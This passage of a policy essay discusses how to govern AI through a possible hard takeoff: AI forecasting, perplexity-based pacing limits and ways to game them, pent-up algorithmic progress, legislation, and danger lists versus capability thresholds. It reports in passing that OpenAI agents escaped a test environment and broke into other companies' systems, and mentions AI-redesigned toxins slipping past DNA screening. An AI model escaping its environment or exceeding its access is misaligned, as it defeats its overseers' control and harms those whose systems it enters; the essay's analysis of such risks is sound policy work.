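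An AI could also write the questions. To test this, researchers could train a model only on text from before 1895 and ask it which new medical technologies to expect. The model would show foresight only if X-rays appeared on a fairly short list, because a list of a million possibilities would include some correct ones by luck. An AI could plausibly do well at predicting capabilities that follow from known physics, but to predict those that depend on an undiscovered fact, it would have to discover that fact first.

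In a hard takeoff, the forecaster may also be less capable than the system doing the inventing. By Vinge's principle, it will then fail to predict some of that system's actions, just as people would. If the most capable system makes the forecasts itself, people have to trust it without a track record to check, because it would be forecasting kinds of events that have never happened.

AI forecasts will probably be most useful just after a surprise. Once somebody has described a new weapon, an AI can answer thousands of questions about who might build it and which defences would work before a committee could meet. Tetlock made a similar distinction for human superforecasters, who can forecast answers to the kinds of questions that followed the September 11 attacks, though he had no evidence that they could have foreseen the attacks. Fast answers would shorten the delay between a discovery and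 a sensible response if officials are willing to act on them.

### Limits on pace

Slowing AI development would give every other measure more time to work, whatever the surprise turned out to be. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in July 2026 that AI development might need pacing to leave "enough time for society to harden" around new capabilities, after the company's agents escaped a test environment and broke into other companies' systems. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes why companies find this hard. They might all prefer a slower race, but any company that slows down alone loses ground.

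On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a shared limit on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limit could rise as safety methods improve and as people become more capable. To pass each threshold, a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents limits of this kind as a condition for continuing to build AI. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the proposal does not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obey it, or what would happen to a company that did not.

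#### What to measure

OpenAI's preferred measure is perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts text. Suppose a model reads a passage of N words and gives probability p₁ to the first word, p₂ to the second, and so on. Its loss is L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)/N, and its perplexity is e^L. A model that gives every correct word a probability of 5% has a perplexity of 20. If that probability rises to 10%, the perplexity falls to 10.

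Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most techniques in modern AI draw on an intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large body of text. Pachocki proposes that developers agree not to pass certain limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until people can understand and monitor AI well enough. Such limits could help with unforeseen powers because nobody has to name the powers to set the limits. A model that predicts everything better will probably also be better at things that no test covers.

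Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December by publishing his company's figures and offering to collaborate. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan agrees that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, but he sees drawbacks in using loss as the limit. Loss does not reflect what a model learns from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which it practises tasks and receives rewards for good results.

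Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability, largely because o3 had more reinforcement learning. A limit set at GPT-4o's loss would therefore have allowed o3. According to Lorica, Anthropic also warns that such a limit would give companies a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own.

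Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that companies could game the perplexity measure, for example by building a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. The model would give every word containing a Z a probability of zero, and because −ln 0 is infinite, its perplexity would be infinite too. An auditor would notice this trick at once but might miss subtler ones. They also think that existing models may already be good enough for later training to turn them into superhuman AI researchers, which could then get around the limit. They still support the proposal, because an imperfect standard slows progress somewhat and companies can improve it later.

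#### Progress that builds up behind a limit

Researchers would keep finding better methods even if they could not use them. If the efficiency of training algorithms grows 2.5-fold a year, a two-year limit would leave companies with about a sixfold improvement (2.5² = 6.25) ready to use. AI could then advance suddenly when the limit ends or somebody breaks it, so the limit might help cause the hard takeoff it was meant to prevent. Larsen and colleagues would reduce this danger by raising the limit gradually and by also restricting research on algorithms.

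MacAskill and Moorhouse suggested almost the opposite in 2025. They thought improving algorithms sooner might help, because less room for improvement would remain by the time AI could do the research itself. Both proposals are meant to avoid a sudden jump. Bringing progress forward made more sense while AI contributed little to AI research. By late 2026 it contributed a good deal, so faster work on algorithms was more likely to start the feedback loop than to use up the possible improvements beforehand.

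Limiting how capable each model may be would not limit invention either. Suppose AI does all research and models stop improving, but computing power for running them still grows 2.5-fold a year. After three years there would be about 16 times as many AI researchers. With λ at 0.75, they would invent 16^0.75 = 8 times as fast, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. Slowing the arrival of new technology would also require limiting how much AI people run, or what they use it for.

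#### Legal limits

A law can bind every company in a country, including those that would drop out of a voluntary agreement. In the United States, the draft SAFE AI Act would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow and would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes it as a discussion draft with one Republican backer. Most of the act's measures would take 18 months to start, so if Congress passed it on the first day of 2027, they would begin in July 2028. Lorica reports that Pachocki expects a possible burst of advances in training algorithms as early as 2027, which would be before most of the measures began.

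This is the Collingridge dilemma again, with less time between acting too early and acting too late. Legislators could shorten the delay by giving an agency emergency powers that take effect immediately, though the agency might use them badly. An American law would also not bind developers in other countries, and MacAskill and Moorhouse think such regulation would probably need international agreement to be effective.

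### Listed dangers and general capability

Governments can write rules about specific dangers, such as a ban on AI that helps people make nerve gas, or they can write rules that apply to any system above some level of capability. Rules about specific dangers are easier to enforce because inspectors know what to look for and companies know what to avoid, but they cover only the dangers that the people writing them have thought of.

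The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, combines the two approaches. It bans any toxic chemical that people make or keep for use as a weapon, whether or not anyone has heard of it. It also lists particular chemicals that countries must declare and let inspectors check, and only these lists give inspectors something definite to look for. The Novichok nerve agent that attackers used in the English city of Salisbury in 2018 was not on the lists. Its use was still illegal under the general ban, but countries had no duty to declare stocks of it under the lists until an amendment took effect in 2020.

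AI can make lists of known dangers easier to evade. Companies that make DNA to order compare each request with sequences from known toxins and germs. In 2025, researchers at Microsoft and other organisations showed that AI could redesign the sequences of known toxins so that screening software missed many of the new versions. The software's makers then improved it. They could do so because the redesigned toxins were variants of ones already on the list, which an entirely new kind of molecule would not be.

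Rules based on general capability can work without a list of dangers, but they require a way to measure capability. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) warned that such laws mostly assume AI advances through larger training runs, while companies were turning to methods that let a model reason for longer when it answers. OpenAI has since called for mandatory national rules based on capability (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). Testing what models can do is better than counting operations, but a test still covers only abilities that somebody thought to test. General rules can also miss narrow systems. A program that only designs molecules might design an extremely harmful one without ever approaching a threshold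 for general capability.

Another approach is to make developers show that a product is safe before they can sell it, as Altman and Brockman would require at each threshold. In 1960 a drug company asked the US Food and Drug Administration to approve thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. The reviewer, Frances Kelsey, found the evidence of safety inadequate and kept asking for more. She did not know that the drug caused severe birth defects. Doctors in Germany and Australia linked the drug to the defects in late 1961, while the application was still pending, and the company withdrew it. Thalidomide harmed about 10,000 babies worldwide but few in the United States.

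Kelsey's caution protected Americans from an effect nobody had foreseen. It worked because the burden of proof was on the company, she was willing to use her authority, and people elsewhere discovered the harm during the delay. A regulator could impose the same kind of delay on an AI system. But if a superintelligence's first serious mistake affected every country at once, the regulator would have no earlier case to learn from.
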